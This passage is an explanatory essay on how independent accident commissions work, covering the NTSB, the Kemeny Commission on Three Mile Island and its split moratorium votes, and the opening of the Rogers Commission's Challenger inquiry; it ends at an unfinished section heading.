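# Independent accident commissions: how they restore trust, restart programs and change them

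## What an accident commission is and what it is supposed to achieve

An accident commission is a temporary panel that a government or an agency appoints to explain one accident and recommend changes. It is formally separate from the organisation whose operation failed. US presidents appointed such panels after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and the head of NASA, the US space agency, appointed one after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. The activity usually stops while the panel gathers evidence and holds hearings, and resumes some time after the panel publishes its report and recommendations.

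When a program restarts after an accident commission's report, it is hard to tell from outside whether the commission changed the program or only made the restart acceptable, because officials accept the recommendations in either case. A commission can also do both, getting a faulty part fixed for good while calming a public that would otherwise have asked for more changes. The answer depends on the kind of panel, who had the power to act on its report, and which of its repairs still held years later.

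### Four kinds of inquiry

Several inquiries often run at once after a serious accident, and news reports tend to call them all "investigations". They differ in who picks and pays the investigators, who holds the evidence, and whether anyone can force witnesses to talk.

| Kind of inquiry | Who appoints it | Who pays | Who holds the evidence | Can it compel testimony? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's internal review | The operator's managers | The operator | The operator | Only from its own staff, as their employer |
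| Ad hoc presidential or legislative commission | The president, legislative leaders or both | The public | The operator and government agencies, which the commission must ask | Only if a law gives it that power |
| Board that an agency head appoints | The agency head | The agency | Often the same agency | Seldom in its own right |
| Standing investigator | Nobody, after the accident: it already exists | The public | The investigator, with help from the companies involved | Yes |

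An internal review has the people who know the machine best, and it can start the day of the accident. But the managers who choose the reviewers and decide how much to publish may have made decisions that contributed to the accident. Though the findings may well be right, outsiders have no good way to check them, so the review does little for trust.

Ad hoc commissions address that weakness by bringing in outsiders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026), the US Congress has created more than 170 commissions since 1989, on subjects from motor-fuel taxes to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The law or order that creates a commission includes its charge, which specifies what it must examine, by when and with what powers. Deadlines have ranged from less than six months to three years or more.

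A commission's mandate can strictly limit what it produces. In 2009, Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to find the causes of the banking crisis. Congress did not ask for recommendations, so the commission made none. Congress passed its main banking reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, in 2010, months before the commission reported.

Who appoints the members matters too. Democratic leaders chose six of that commission's ten members and Republican leaders chose four, and the members approved the final report six to four along the same line. The commission on the 11 September attacks had equal numbers from each side. It adopted its report unanimously, and Congress passed most of its recommendations into law. To guide people designing new panels, Nick Tonckens and Heather Szilagyi compared the two in a survey of six congressional commissions, which Andy Wright introduced on the legal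 website Just Security. Two cases cannot prove much, and the parties disagreed about banks before the commission began. Still, opponents can more easily ignore a panel that splits along party lines.

Congress gave subpoena power, the legal right to demand testimony and documents, to only nine commissions between 1989 and early 2019, and they rarely used it. The 11 September commission issued three subpoenas, to the aviation regulator, the Defense Department and New York City, and settled all three without going to court. Its two chairs later stressed that the threat alone was a strong incentive. According to the financial commission's chairman, the rating agency Moody's began to hand over documents only after it received a subpoena. A president cannot grant this power by executive order, so a presidential panel has it only when Congress passes a law.

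An agency head can also appoint a board, which typically reports to that person or to the president. The main advantage is speed, since the board can start while memories are fresh. But if the agency runs the program that failed, as NASA ran the shuttle, the person who appointed the board becomes a subject of its inquiry, and the agency holds the records the board needs.

### The standing investigator and the limits of its power

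A standing investigator is a permanent body that investigates every serious accident in its field. The best-known American example is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant railway, road, marine and pipeline accidents. Because the body already exists when an accident happens, nobody with a stake in the accident chooses the investigators.

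The NTSB began in 1967 as an agency inside the Department of Transportation. Congress moved it out in 1974, reasoning that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" from every other federal agency, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025). The department writes safety rules and its aviation arm runs air traffic control, so an accident may expose the department's own failings. The president nominates the board's five members for five-year terms, the Senate confirms them, and Congress funds the agency.

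Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the NTSB must establish the facts of an accident and its cause or probable cause. Its investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies in most cases. Those agencies may take part in the investigation but not in determining probable cause. If the attorney general finds signs of an intentional crime, priority passes to the FBI. The NTSB does not settle blame or liability. In *NTSB Investigation Process*, the National Agricultural Aviation Association tells member pilots that the board's inquiries are fact-finding "with no adverse parties".

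Even a permanent investigator needs the companies it investigates, since they know how their equipment works. The NTSB has about 400 employees and adopted 1,436 investigation reports in 2025. It manages this by making manufacturers, airlines and other organisations formal parties to an investigation. *The Party System* (NTSB, 2025) sets out the rules. Party members answer to the NTSB, and no one in a legal or litigation role may serve. They check the factual reports for accuracy but take no part in the analysis or the writing of the final report. They may propose their own findings, which the NTSB puts in a public file.

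The NTSB can sue in federal court under 49 USC 1151 to enforce its powers to investigate aircraft accidents, but it cannot sue to enforce its recommendations. When it sends one to the secretary of transportation, the U.S. Code gives the secretary 90 days to reply in writing that the department will adopt it in full, adopt part of it or refuse. The secretary can legally refuse as long as the reply gives reasons.

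The NTSB reports that recipients carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. That figure excludes open recommendations and counts a new line in a maintenance manual the same as a new federal rule. After a seaplane crash killed ten people in 2022, for example, the manufacturer told mechanics to replace a small lock ring every time they take apart or repair one part of the tail. The NTSB closed that recommendation in April 2026, according to its *Safety Recommendations*.

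More expensive changes take longer, as the midair collision near Washington shows. On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided close to Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both. Within six weeks the NTSB warned that helicopters on one route flew too close to aircraft using one of the runways, and according to the NTSB, the secretary of transportation acted immediately.

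The larger remedy was a receiver called ADS-B In, which shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. The NTSB had recommended wider use of it before the collision. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, had replied in a letter, quoted by the trade publication The Air Current, that it would "not pursue any additional ADS-B requirements at this time". The NTSB finished its investigation in January 2026 and included the FAA's failure to carry out earlier recommendations in its statement of probable cause.

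The same investigation produced 50 new recommendations. Six months later, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy wrote that the country was "no closer today" to closing many of the gaps (*Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, 2026). In September the NTSB rated the FAA's answers to 11 of 33 recommendations "unacceptable" (Shepardson, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, 2026). The NTSB can publish that rating and lobby Congress, but it has no other means of pressing the FAA to act.

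The investigator had identified the missing equipment, but requiring it still needed action by a regulator and both chambers of Congress. A Senate bill fell one vote short in the House under a procedure that required a two-thirds majority, and the House then passed a rival bill by 396 votes to 10. On 17 November 2026 two leading senators announced a deal to require the receivers on airliners and other civilian aircraft, but lawmakers had still not settled the rules for military aircraft, according to Funk (2026), in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate after deadly American Airlines-Black Hawk*.

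Temporary commissions can also only make recommendations, and they are usually less able to keep pressing for them. Congress or the executive branch decides whether to act on the recommendations. An agency head, a regulator, a legislature or sometimes a court decides whether the program restarts. A commission almost never has the authority to "clear" a program to resume, even if a newspaper credits it with doing so.

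### Repairs, restarts and reforms

Suppose a town runs a cable car up a mountain. A clamp slips off the cable, and a cabin falls, killing four people. The town council imposes a moratorium, which is an official halt to an activity for a set period or until the operator meets certain conditions. The council also appoints three engineers from elsewhere to find out what happened.

The engineers find a worn clamp. They also find that the inspectors had noticed the wear twice and told the operations manager, whose bonus grows with every day the line runs. The engineers recommend that the town fit a stronger clamp to every cabin and move the inspectors into a separate office with authority to stop the line.

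These are bounded recommendations, a finite list of specified repairs that someone can check off. The list does not include the open question of whether the town should run a cable car on that slope at all. The council makes both items restart conditions, which the operator must meet before the line reopens. Eleven weeks later the cabins carry passengers again. This is resumption, which in other fields can be a launch, a reactor licence, a drilling permit or the training run of an AI model.

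The new clamp is a technical repair, which an engineer can test by hanging twice the working load on it. The inspectors' office is an organisational change, and on opening day the council can confirm only that it exists and has a budget. Nobody can yet know whether an inspector will stop the line on the busiest Saturday in August, or whether one who does will keep the job.

If the office still stops the line when it should five years later, the town has achieved a lasting reform, which is a change in organisation, law or practice that still works years after the restart. If the council merges the office back into operations in the third year to save two salaries, the town keeps the better clamps but returns to its old management.

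People must be able to confirm a restart condition before the restart, which favours physical fixes such as clamps. Organisational change needs an implementation monitor, a body separate from the operator that keeps checking after the line reopens whether the operator has carried out the recommendations. The NTSB does some of this work by following each recommendation until it can close it, which usually takes several years. A temporary panel has normally disbanded by then.

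Besides a diagnosis, the town wanted its three engineers to provide legitimacy, meaning acceptance by the public and lawmakers that the people running a program have the right to go on running it. Wright uses a similar idea, the belief that an institution or leader "has the right to govern", to explain why Americans keep calling for commissions after national shocks despite their mixed record. Wright is referring to the legitimacy of the commission itself, but some of that can pass to what the commission endorses. The Congressional Research Service notes that the prestige of well-known members can transfer to the solutions they recommend. Passengers who cannot assess a clamp themselves can still judge whether three engineers from another town had any reason to lie about it.

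### Damage control, or a way past deadlock

Renewed trust and a restarted program fit two different accounts of what commissions are for. Critics see commissions as damage control. Appointing a panel lets politicians show concern without taking a position, and they can claim credit if the report is popular or let the panel take the blame if it is not. Meanwhile, public anger cools, and the later debate is about a list of repairs instead of whether the program should exist.

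Defenders reply that ordinary politics often blocks changes that most lawmakers privately want, because each has a district or a party to protect. A respected outside panel gives them a package they can accept together. Congress used this method five times to close military bases. A commission drew up the whole list, and members considered it under special fast-track rules, which protected each of them from the charge of failing to save the local base. But the closures depended heavily on those rules, which Congress only occasionally grants to commissions.

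## 1979: the Kemeny Commission and the moratorium that failed by one vote

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a pump stopped at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the water that cooled the reactor, a relief valve opened to let off steam, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed. But the valve then stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it for more than two hours, while a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. A gauge misled the operators into believing that the system held too much water, so they cut the emergency supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to fewer than 100. About half of the core melted, although nobody knew that for years.

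The concrete building around the reactor held, and very little of the most dangerous radioactive material escaped. But officials contradicted one another for days, and the governor advised pregnant women and young children to leave the area. Some officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, wrongly concluded that a hydrogen bubble might explode. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history by the NRC's historian, describes an accident that did little physical harm but left years of anger and anxiety.

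### Twelve members and six months

President Jimmy Carter announced an independent commission on 5 April and formally created it six days later. He gave it six months from its first meeting to investigate the causes of the accident and recommend ways to make nuclear plants safer.

President Carter chose as chairman John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, who by his own account had never heard of the NRC. The other eleven members included a physician, a nuclear engineer, Arizona governor Bruce Babbitt, Washington lawyer Harry McPherson, and Anne Trunk, who lived near the plant. According to Walker, the White House deliberately kept out anyone associated with strong views for or against nuclear power. But Kemeny (1979), in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, recalled that the members' opinions ranged from strongly pro-nuclear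 to strongly anti-nuclear.

Congress gave the commission subpoena power, which most presidential panels lack. Its chief counsel proposed demanding every piece of paper that a company held on the reactor, which he guessed might mean 100,000 pages. Kemeny told him he was out of his mind, then signed the subpoenas. The staff took more than 150 sworn depositions and filled about 300 feet of shelves with documents.

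### From a stuck valve to the people around it

The first explanation was that minor equipment faults had started the accident and operator errors had made it serious. Kemeny says the commission began with much the same view. At its first hearing under oath, it asked the operators and their supervisors why they had turned off the water. They all testified that nothing had prepared them for what they faced. The commission's staff then checked the training simulator, a computer that imitates the control room, and found that nobody had programmed it to reproduce the conditions of the accident.

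The operators had also scored well above the national average on the NRC's examinations. If better-than-average operators were unprepared, replacing them would not have helped, so the commission looked at the examinations. A candidate could fail badly on the safety systems and still pass overall. According to the article *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, an operator needed a high-school education, two years' experience at any kind of power plant and a score of 70% on the examination.

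The most damaging evidence was a document from Babcock and Wilcox, the company that made the reactor's steam system. In September 1977 a valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also turned off the emergency water. They noticed the open valve after 20 minutes, and their newly fuelled reactor was running at under a tenth of its power, so the consequences were minor. A Babcock and Wilcox engineer named Dunn worked out why they had made the mistake. Boiling water could push up the level in the pressurizer, the tank whose gauge operators watched, while the core ran dry. Dunn wrote 13 months before Three Mile Island that the company should warn its customers.

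The memo went to the training division, which doubted it, and then to a second division, which was busy with new NRC regulations. When the heads of the two divisions met at a coffee machine, one claimed to have said that Dunn was right, but the other heard that everything was all right. The company sent out the instructions two weeks after the accident. Inside the NRC, an inspector with the same worry failed to persuade superiors and finally reached two of the agency's five commissioners on 21 March 1979. They asked for an investigation, but the accident happened seven days later.

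The commission shifted the explanation for the accident from one valve to the training of operators, the handling of warnings and the regulator itself. It found that an NRC inspector had checked the plant a few months earlier by reading the company's paperwork, without looking at any equipment. It also concluded that nobody was running the agency. Kemeny said that if someone had prevented this accident, a similar one would eventually have happened.

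### Forty-four recommendations

The commission gave Carter its report on 30 October 1979, and it became public the next day. The report made 44 recommendations. Thirty-six were unanimous, and none of the other eight received more than one vote against.

The first recommendation of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island was to replace the NRC's five-member leadership with a single administrator from outside the agency, whom the president could dismiss at will. The commission also proposed a permanent committee of up to 15 members to oversee the agency and the industry and report to the president and Congress at least once a year. Kemeny told Congress that the members would not have voted for either proposal without the other, since a lone administrator might lean towards the industry.

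The commission wanted the utilities that run the plants to meet higher management standards as a condition of holding a licence. Operators would have to graduate from an accredited institution that taught the principles of reactor science before they trained on the job. The commission also asked for a single panel in each control room showing the few readings that reveal whether the core is in trouble. The NRC's method had produced an emergency planning zone of two miles around the plant, but officials had ended up planning to evacuate people up to 20 miles away. The commission therefore wanted state and local emergency plans approved before any new plant received a licence, and new plants built in remote areas as far as feasible.

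An inspector can check most of these recommendations by confirming, for example, that a panel or an evacuation plan exists. The commission's central conclusion was harder to check, because it called for "fundamental changes" in the organisation and practices of the NRC and "above all" in its attitudes. Thomas Pigford, the nuclear engineer among the members, objected in a supplementary statement that the commission had not examined attitudes directly and that no rule could change them. He thought it made more sense to address the lack of any mechanism for learning from experience at other plants. An agency can build such a mechanism, and an auditor can inspect it. Kemeny and most of the others feared that the same people would carry out every recommendation without changing their attitudes.

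### Three votes and no moratorium

Distrust of the regulator raised the question of whether it should keep approving plants while others reformed it. The commissioners argued about a moratorium at their meetings of 16, 20 and 21 October and voted on three versions.

The version of the moratorium that the commissioners discussed most would have barred new construction permits until the commission, the NRC and Congress had all finished their inquiries, and until the president and Congress had "an adequate opportunity" to consider the recommendations, including the one on restructuring the NRC. Six members voted for it, four voted against and two abstained, leaving it one vote short of the seven needed for adoption. In *Supplemental View by John G. Kemeny*, attached to the report, Kemeny (1979) wrote: "I very much regret that this important recommendation failed". He was also one of four members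 who backed a stronger version, a flat two-year halt.

| What would have stopped | Until when | For | Not for |
|---|---|---|---|
| New construction permits | The inquiries were complete, and the president and Congress had been able to consider the recommendations | 6 | 4 against, 2 abstaining |
| New construction permits and early site work | The NRC or its successor adopted rules that kept new plants away from population centres | 6 | 3 against, 3 abstaining |
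| New construction permits | Two years had passed | 4 | 8 |

Eight of the twelve commissioners voted for at least one version of the moratorium. They all wanted a halt but disagreed on what should end it, as they explained at a joint hearing of Senate and House subcommittees (transcript in U.S. Congress, *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident*, 1980). McPherson rejected the first version because nobody could tell when an opportunity had become adequate. "Does it mean 3 years or next month?" he asked. He also objected to the two-year halt, because Congress could let it pass without acting. He proposed the version tied to siting, which Kemeny rejected because the existing NRC could have written a new siting policy and declared the halt over.

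Kemeny could have given the siting version the seventh vote it needed, and McPherson could have done the same for the first version. Cora Marrett, who abstained on the votes, told the hearing that she was not wholly opposed to a halt but could not support one whose purpose and end point were so uncertain.

Two of the three versions would have passed with a simple majority of those voting, but the rules required seven votes. Carolyn Lewis, another member, complained that the rules had come late. Kemeny replied that he had proposed a threshold of eight on 14 August, and that the members had unanimously settled on seven at their last meeting. He wanted enough agreement for people to listen. The rule probably helped to produce the near-unanimity on the other 44 items, but it also made a divided verdict on the largest question look as if the commission had reached no verdict.

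None of the three versions of the moratorium would have shut down a running reactor or halted work on a plant that already had its permit. The Harvard Crimson's *Key Legislators Criticize Nuclear Panel's Findings* counted 70 commercial reactors in the country at the time, and another 91 under construction or with construction permits.

The commission did adopt a broader condition in its eighth recommendation on the NRC, which covered operating licences as well as construction permits and so applied to plants that were nearly finished. Before issuing either, the agency should consider new safety improvements, review whether the company was competent to run a plant, and make the licence conditional on approved emergency plans. All twelve members voted for this. Theodore Taylor, who had supported every version of the moratorium, called it a strong moratorium in itself. Patrick Haggerty, who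 had drafted it, had voted against a general halt each time, and McPherson told the hearing that several absent members did not think they had voted for one.

The adopted text could be read strictly or loosely. Kemeny told Congress that the NRC must first check whether the improvements "have indeed been incorporated" in a plant, but the text called only for the agency to "assess the need" for them, case by case. The NRC could comply by writing an assessment, and it would decide for itself whether it had complied, even though the commission had just condemned its judgment.

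### The charge of evasion

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader thought the commission had been too timid. In *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, he argued that a majority had wanted some form of halt but Kemeny had not led them to agree on a text, and that the commission had read its charge too narrowly by refusing to ask whether nuclear power should continue. The commission itself had warned that reforms would fail if unchanged organisations carried them out with unchanged attitudes, and Nader thought the obvious conclusion was a halt until those changes were in place. He noted that the industry was relieved, and one representative summed up the report as "Proceed, but proceed with caution".

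Several legislators agreed with him. Representative Edward Markey, who had written a House proposal for a moratorium on construction permits, compared the commission to someone who finds a fault in a car and tries to repair it "while it is still moving". Representative Morris Udall had opposed a moratorium before the accident and now leaned towards a conditional one. Representative Peter Kostmayer asked what assurance people living beside the existing reactors had, a concern that a halt on new plants could not have addressed. In a poll by the Associated Press and NBC News, a majority of Americans favoured stopping construction until someone could assure the public's safety.

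Pigford and Haggerty had serious reasons to oppose a moratorium. The commission had studied one plant, one utility, one manufacturer and the regulator. It had not compared the risks of nuclear power with those of coal, or asked what a delay would cost. Haggerty said that recommending a general halt would have meant judging a whole industry on the basis of a limited review. Kemeny added that the decision belonged to elected officials, who knew how the members had voted.

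Nader's account is unfair to Kemeny in one respect, since Kemeny argued for the first version of the moratorium at two meetings and voted for two of the three versions. It is harder to dismiss on the siting version, which would have passed with Kemeny's vote. The argument about evidence is also weaker than Pigford supposed. Good reason to doubt the agency checking the utilities was enough to justify a pause of some months, even without proof that every utility was as weak as the one at Three Mile Island, and the commission had unanimously given such a reason.

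### Carter's answer and the licensing pause

The White House staff accepted 38 of the 44 recommendations outright, according to Walker. They objected to the proposal for a single administrator, which they thought would make regulatory decisions more political and which had no support among the key members of Congress. They were also considering the electricity supply, with 38 new plants due for completion by the end of 1982, and the 1980 election, in which a Democratic challenger might campaign against nuclear power.

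In *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island*, his remarks to the press on 7 December, Carter (1979) agreed "fully with the letter and the spirit" of the recommendations but declined the first. He kept the five commissioners and promised their chairman the powers of a chief executive, especially in an emergency. He removed Joseph Hendrie as chairman, though Hendrie stayed on as a commissioner, and promised a successor from outside the agency. He offered an advisory committee to report on progress instead of the recommended permanent oversight committee. He moved responsibility for emergency planning outside the plants to the Federal Emergency Management Agency and asked the government to carry out virtually everything else.

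Carter said the country did not "have the luxury" of a long moratorium, because one nuclear plant could replace 35,000 barrels of oil a day and Iran was in upheaval. The NRC had already decided on its own to stop issuing construction permits and operating licences while it worked out new requirements. Carter endorsed the pause and told the agency to finish within six months.

The country got a halt anyway, and on paper it was broader than the one the commission had rejected, because it delayed finished plants as well as new projects. But the NRC set the conditions for lifting it and decided when it had met them, the arrangement Kemeny had refused to vote for.

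The NRC resumed licensing in stages. In February 1980 it allowed the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee to load fuel and run tests at low power. In August it issued the first full-power licence since the accident, to the second reactor at North Anna in Virginia, and it issued more than forty others by the end of the decade. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which was already shut down for refuelling when the accident happened, did not restart until 1985.

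Some of the reforms were in place before the NRC issued the first full-power licence. It had installed a direct telephone line from every operating plant to its headquarters, set up an office to collect and study malfunction reports, and tightened the requirements for operators' licences. That same August it ruled that no new plant could receive an operating licence without a satisfactory emergency plan. The rule required detailed planning for about ten miles around a plant and precautions against contaminated food out to fifty miles.

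Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980, which Carter sent to Congress in March and which took effect in June, made the chairman the agency's principal executive, with sole command in an emergency. No outside chairman took office under Carter. John Ahearne, a sitting commissioner who was meant to serve temporarily, still held the post when Carter left office, and in March 1981 President Ronald Reagan returned it to Hendrie for a few months.

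### The regulator investigates itself

The NRC had meanwhile commissioned its own inquiry, led by Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer. The inquiry had the weakness of any internal review, because the agency paid for the work and supplied more than fifty of the staff. After taking about 270 depositions, Rogovin's group nevertheless described the NRC as an organisation "not so much badly managed as it is not managed at all". Like the commission, the group recommended a single administrator.

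The inquiry reported on 24 January 1980, seven weeks after Carter had ruled that out. The first version of the moratorium would have kept construction permits on hold at least until this report was delivered. The inquiry's cost had grown from $450,000 to $3 million, and the Washington Post called it a disappointment with little new in it. The repetition had some value, though, because two groups with different funders had examined the same agency and described it in nearly the same terms.

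The inquiry's independence mattered most on the question of whether managers at Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, had deliberately hidden the seriousness of the accident on its first day. Babbitt had said this was unresolved in his own note to the commission's report. Rogovin found no direct evidence of deliberate concealment and blamed confusion and poor communication. Three of the five NRC commissioners accepted his conclusion, two did not, and Udall called it inadequate.

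None of this restored trust around Harrisburg. In April 1979, 69% of local residents approved of the government's handling of the accident, but by March 1980 only 32% did. Walker attributes the fall partly to the published transcripts of NRC meetings and the criticism in the two reports. That March, about 500 people packed a fire hall in Middletown for a meeting about a plan to release radioactive krypton gas from the damaged building, and some of them called the NRC's staff liars and murderers.

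The governor, Richard Thornburgh, then asked the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of prominent critics of nuclear safety, to check the plan. The group reported that releasing the gas posed no serious radiation hazard but would add to residents' stress. The release went ahead that summer with little protest. One episode cannot show that review by critics generally reassures the public, but Russell Peterson, the environmentalist on Kemeny's commission, had complained that no qualified critic of the industry had tested the commission's work.

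### The industry's own institute

The utilities created the most durable new body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Within two weeks of the accident, their chief executives had formed a committee, reasoning that one badly run plant could ruin them all. INPO began work in January 1980 with a budget of $11 million a year and plans for 200 professional staff. It sends teams to inspect plants, rates them against its own standards and shows utility executives how they compare with one another. One scholar, whom Walker quotes, called this "management by embarrassment".

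INPO was already under way when Kemeny's commission reported, so the commission cannot take credit for founding it. Its executives also wanted to limit how far the NRC would intrude into management. But the institute took up the commission's complaints about training and set up an academy to accredit the utilities' programs. In 1987, after the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators routinely slept on duty, INPO pressed the owner's board until the board replaced the company's top managers.

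Plants ran between 50% and 60% of the time in the 1970s and about 70% a decade later. Emergency shutdowns and workers' radiation doses fell from the mid-1980s. So many things changed at once that nobody can say how much of the improvement came from INPO, the NRC's rules or the fear of another accident. Companies had stopped ordering new reactors, for reasons of cost and politics as well as safety, so most of the plants that improved had been ordered before 1979.

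Much of this was still in place decades later. INPO still inspected plants, NRC inspectors still worked full time at every operating site, and the ten-mile planning zone still applied to large reactors. The NRC kept its five-member structure and its stronger chairman. The rule on emergency plans also survived, but in altered form. New York State and one of its counties refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which never entered commercial service, and in 1987 the NRC changed the rule so that a utility's own plan could suffice where local governments would not cooperate.

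Other reforms did not last. Carter's advisory committee no longer existed by the mid-1980s, which left nobody outside the NRC and the industry with the permanent job of checking on both. In 1999 the NRC abolished the office it had created to study malfunctions and split the office's work among other divisions.

In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001 but let it run into February. Its inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner money. Kemeny's commission had criticised the agency for the same habit of weighing the industry's convenience against safety.

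### Perrow's objection

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that no list of repairs could have dealt with the real cause. In a complex system, small failures in separate parts can interact in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little time to think. A plant with both properties will occasionally have a serious accident even if everyone does the job well, so Perrow called such accidents normal. An extra alarm or safety device may prevent one known sequence of failures but also add new interactions.

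Three Mile Island was Perrow's leading example. Within seconds, a fault in a minor water-cleaning unit had stopped the pumps, closed valves had blocked the backup supply, the relief valve had stuck and the indicator light had misled the crew. None of these failures was disastrous alone. In Perrow's view, investigators apply the label "operator error" once they know which reading mattered. He concluded that the country should give up nuclear power.

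Some of the people closest to the inquiry held similar views. Representative James Weaver, who had led a House task force on the accident, told the congressional hearing that about 100 alarms went off in the first minutes and that the operators were highly competent but faced a situation nobody could have understood. Peterson wrote that the complexity of reactors and ordinary human failings would lead to a much worse accident "somewhere, sometime".

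Kemeny agreed with Weaver that no operator could be ready for every combination of faults, but replied that the errors here were elementary. The crew needed to keep the water from boiling, and nobody had trained them to concentrate on that. Haggerty thought the accident could not have happened if one panel had clearly shown the pressure and temperature of the cooling water.

The Davis-Besse memo is the best evidence against Perrow's argument, which depends on interactions that people cannot foresee. An engineer had foreseen this one in writing more than a year earlier. The failure was that the warning did not reach the operators, and an organisation can fix that. Perrow's defenders can answer that the commission found the memo only because it already knew what to look for. Kemeny described the search as picking little bits out of an enormous haystack, and before the accident every company's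 files held other warnings of problems that never led to accidents.

The two sides disagree about how much of the danger lies in accident sequences that people have already identified. The repairs of 1979 and 1980 targeted those sequences and, by the available measures, worked fairly well. They could do little about combinations of failures that nobody had yet seen, and the commission's charge did not include judging whether the remaining risk was worth accepting.

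## 1986 to 1988: the Rogers Commission and the shuttle's return to flight after Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launching from Florida, killing all seven people aboard. A shuttle's crew rode in a winged orbiter, which was launched with a large tank of liquid fuel and two solid-fuel boosters. Within days NASA's engineers had traced the accident to a joint in the right-hand booster, where hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal the joint.

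The shuttle had flown 24 times before the accident, which grounded the fleet. The Kemeny Commission had spent three meetings arguing about a moratorium on nuclear licences, but the Challenger panel did not have to debate halting flights, because they had already stopped and President Ronald Reagan was committed to resuming them. When he announced the inquiry on 3 February, he was about to propose a budget that gave NASA almost $360 million more than it was spending that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Names 12 for Shuttle Probe*.

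### Why NASA did not investigate itself

NASA had kept control of the inquiry into an earlier fatal accident, the January 1967 fire that killed three astronauts during a launch-pad test of the Apollo 1 spacecraft. The agency's head, James Webb, told President Lyndon Johnson that many people wanted a presidential commission but that NASA was the best organisation to investigate, and Johnson agreed. Congressional committees also reviewed the accident, but they started from NASA's findings.

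Nobody at NASA made that case in 1986, according to the historian John Logsdon's *Return to Flight*. The administrator, James Beggs, was on leave to fight a federal indictment, for which the attorney general later apologised. His deputy, William Graham, was running the agency but had been there only a few weeks, and Beggs and other senior staff had opposed his appointment. Graham discussed the inquiry with the White House by telephone on the night of the accident. Reagan said he decided on a commission three days later, on the flight home from a memorial service in Houston.

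NASA already had a good idea of which part had failed, but the White House worried that an internal inquiry would look like a whitewash. Reagan's spokesman, Larry Speakes, asked reporters to consider the questions they would raise if NASA had appointed the only board. He said an outside panel would have "no ax to grind".

In his executive order of 3 February (White House, 1986), Reagan told the commission to establish the probable cause or causes of the accident, recommend "corrective or other action", report within 120 days and dissolve 60 days after that. The order also required NASA to supply the commission's money, staff and offices. The commission had no subpoena power, though Speakes said Reagan was prepared to grant it if necessary.

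William Rogers, a former attorney general and secretary of state, chaired the commission. Neil Armstrong, the first person to walk on the Moon, was vice chairman. The other ten original members included the physicist Richard Feynman, the test pilot Chuck Yeager, the astronaut Sally Ride and a former editor of the trade magazine Aviation Week. Joseph Sutter, a Boeing engineer, joined later as the thirteenth member.

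The commission considered its members independent because none had worked on Challenger's last mission, but several had close ties to the shuttle program. Ride was still a NASA astronaut, Eugene Covert advised NASA on rocket engines, and General Donald Kutyna had managed the Defense Department's side of the shuttle. Their experience also meant they could follow a technical argument about booster seals without having it explained to them.

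### The night before the launch

Rogers began on friendly terms with NASA, telling its officials at a hearing that the inquiry was not "in any way adversarial" and asking them to volunteer what they knew. That changed on 14 February, at a closed meeting at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. The commission's members learned that on the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had recommended against it, and that the senior NASA managers who approved the launch had never heard about the recommendation.

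The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) reconstructs the evening before the launch from testimony. On the afternoon of 27 January, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26 degrees Fahrenheit (−3 °C) at launch time. Thiokol's engineers in Utah worried that the O-rings would not seal in such cold. Allan McDonald, the company's representative in Florida, told colleagues that whether to launch had to be an engineering decision, not one for program managers.

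Thiokol held two conference calls that evening with managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters. After the first, Marshall's deputy shuttle manager, Judson Lovingood, thought Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested telling Arnold Aldrich, the head of the shuttle program in Houston. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into.

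On the second call the engineers showed charts of earlier seal damage, and Thiokol recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 °C). The company's managers then asked for a private discussion, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Reinartz told the commission that he alone had decided not to pass the matter up to Aldrich.

The commission went into private session on 14 February as soon as it heard the outline of this. It decided that nobody involved in the launch decision could work on NASA's side of the inquiry, and it widened its investigation to NASA's management, the relations between its centres and the chain of command. It also announced that the decision-making process "may have been flawed", and Rogers soon said without qualification that it was. The next day Marshall's managers defended their methods, arguing that the launch criteria had always worked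 (Los Angeles Times, *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers*).

In March Graham replaced NASA's own accident board with a task force whose teams answered to the commission's panels. The commission had only about 15 investigators of its own, so it still depended on NASA for most of the technical work. But it now chose the questions, and it had removed from the group answering them the people with the most to hide.

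### Two causes and a long history

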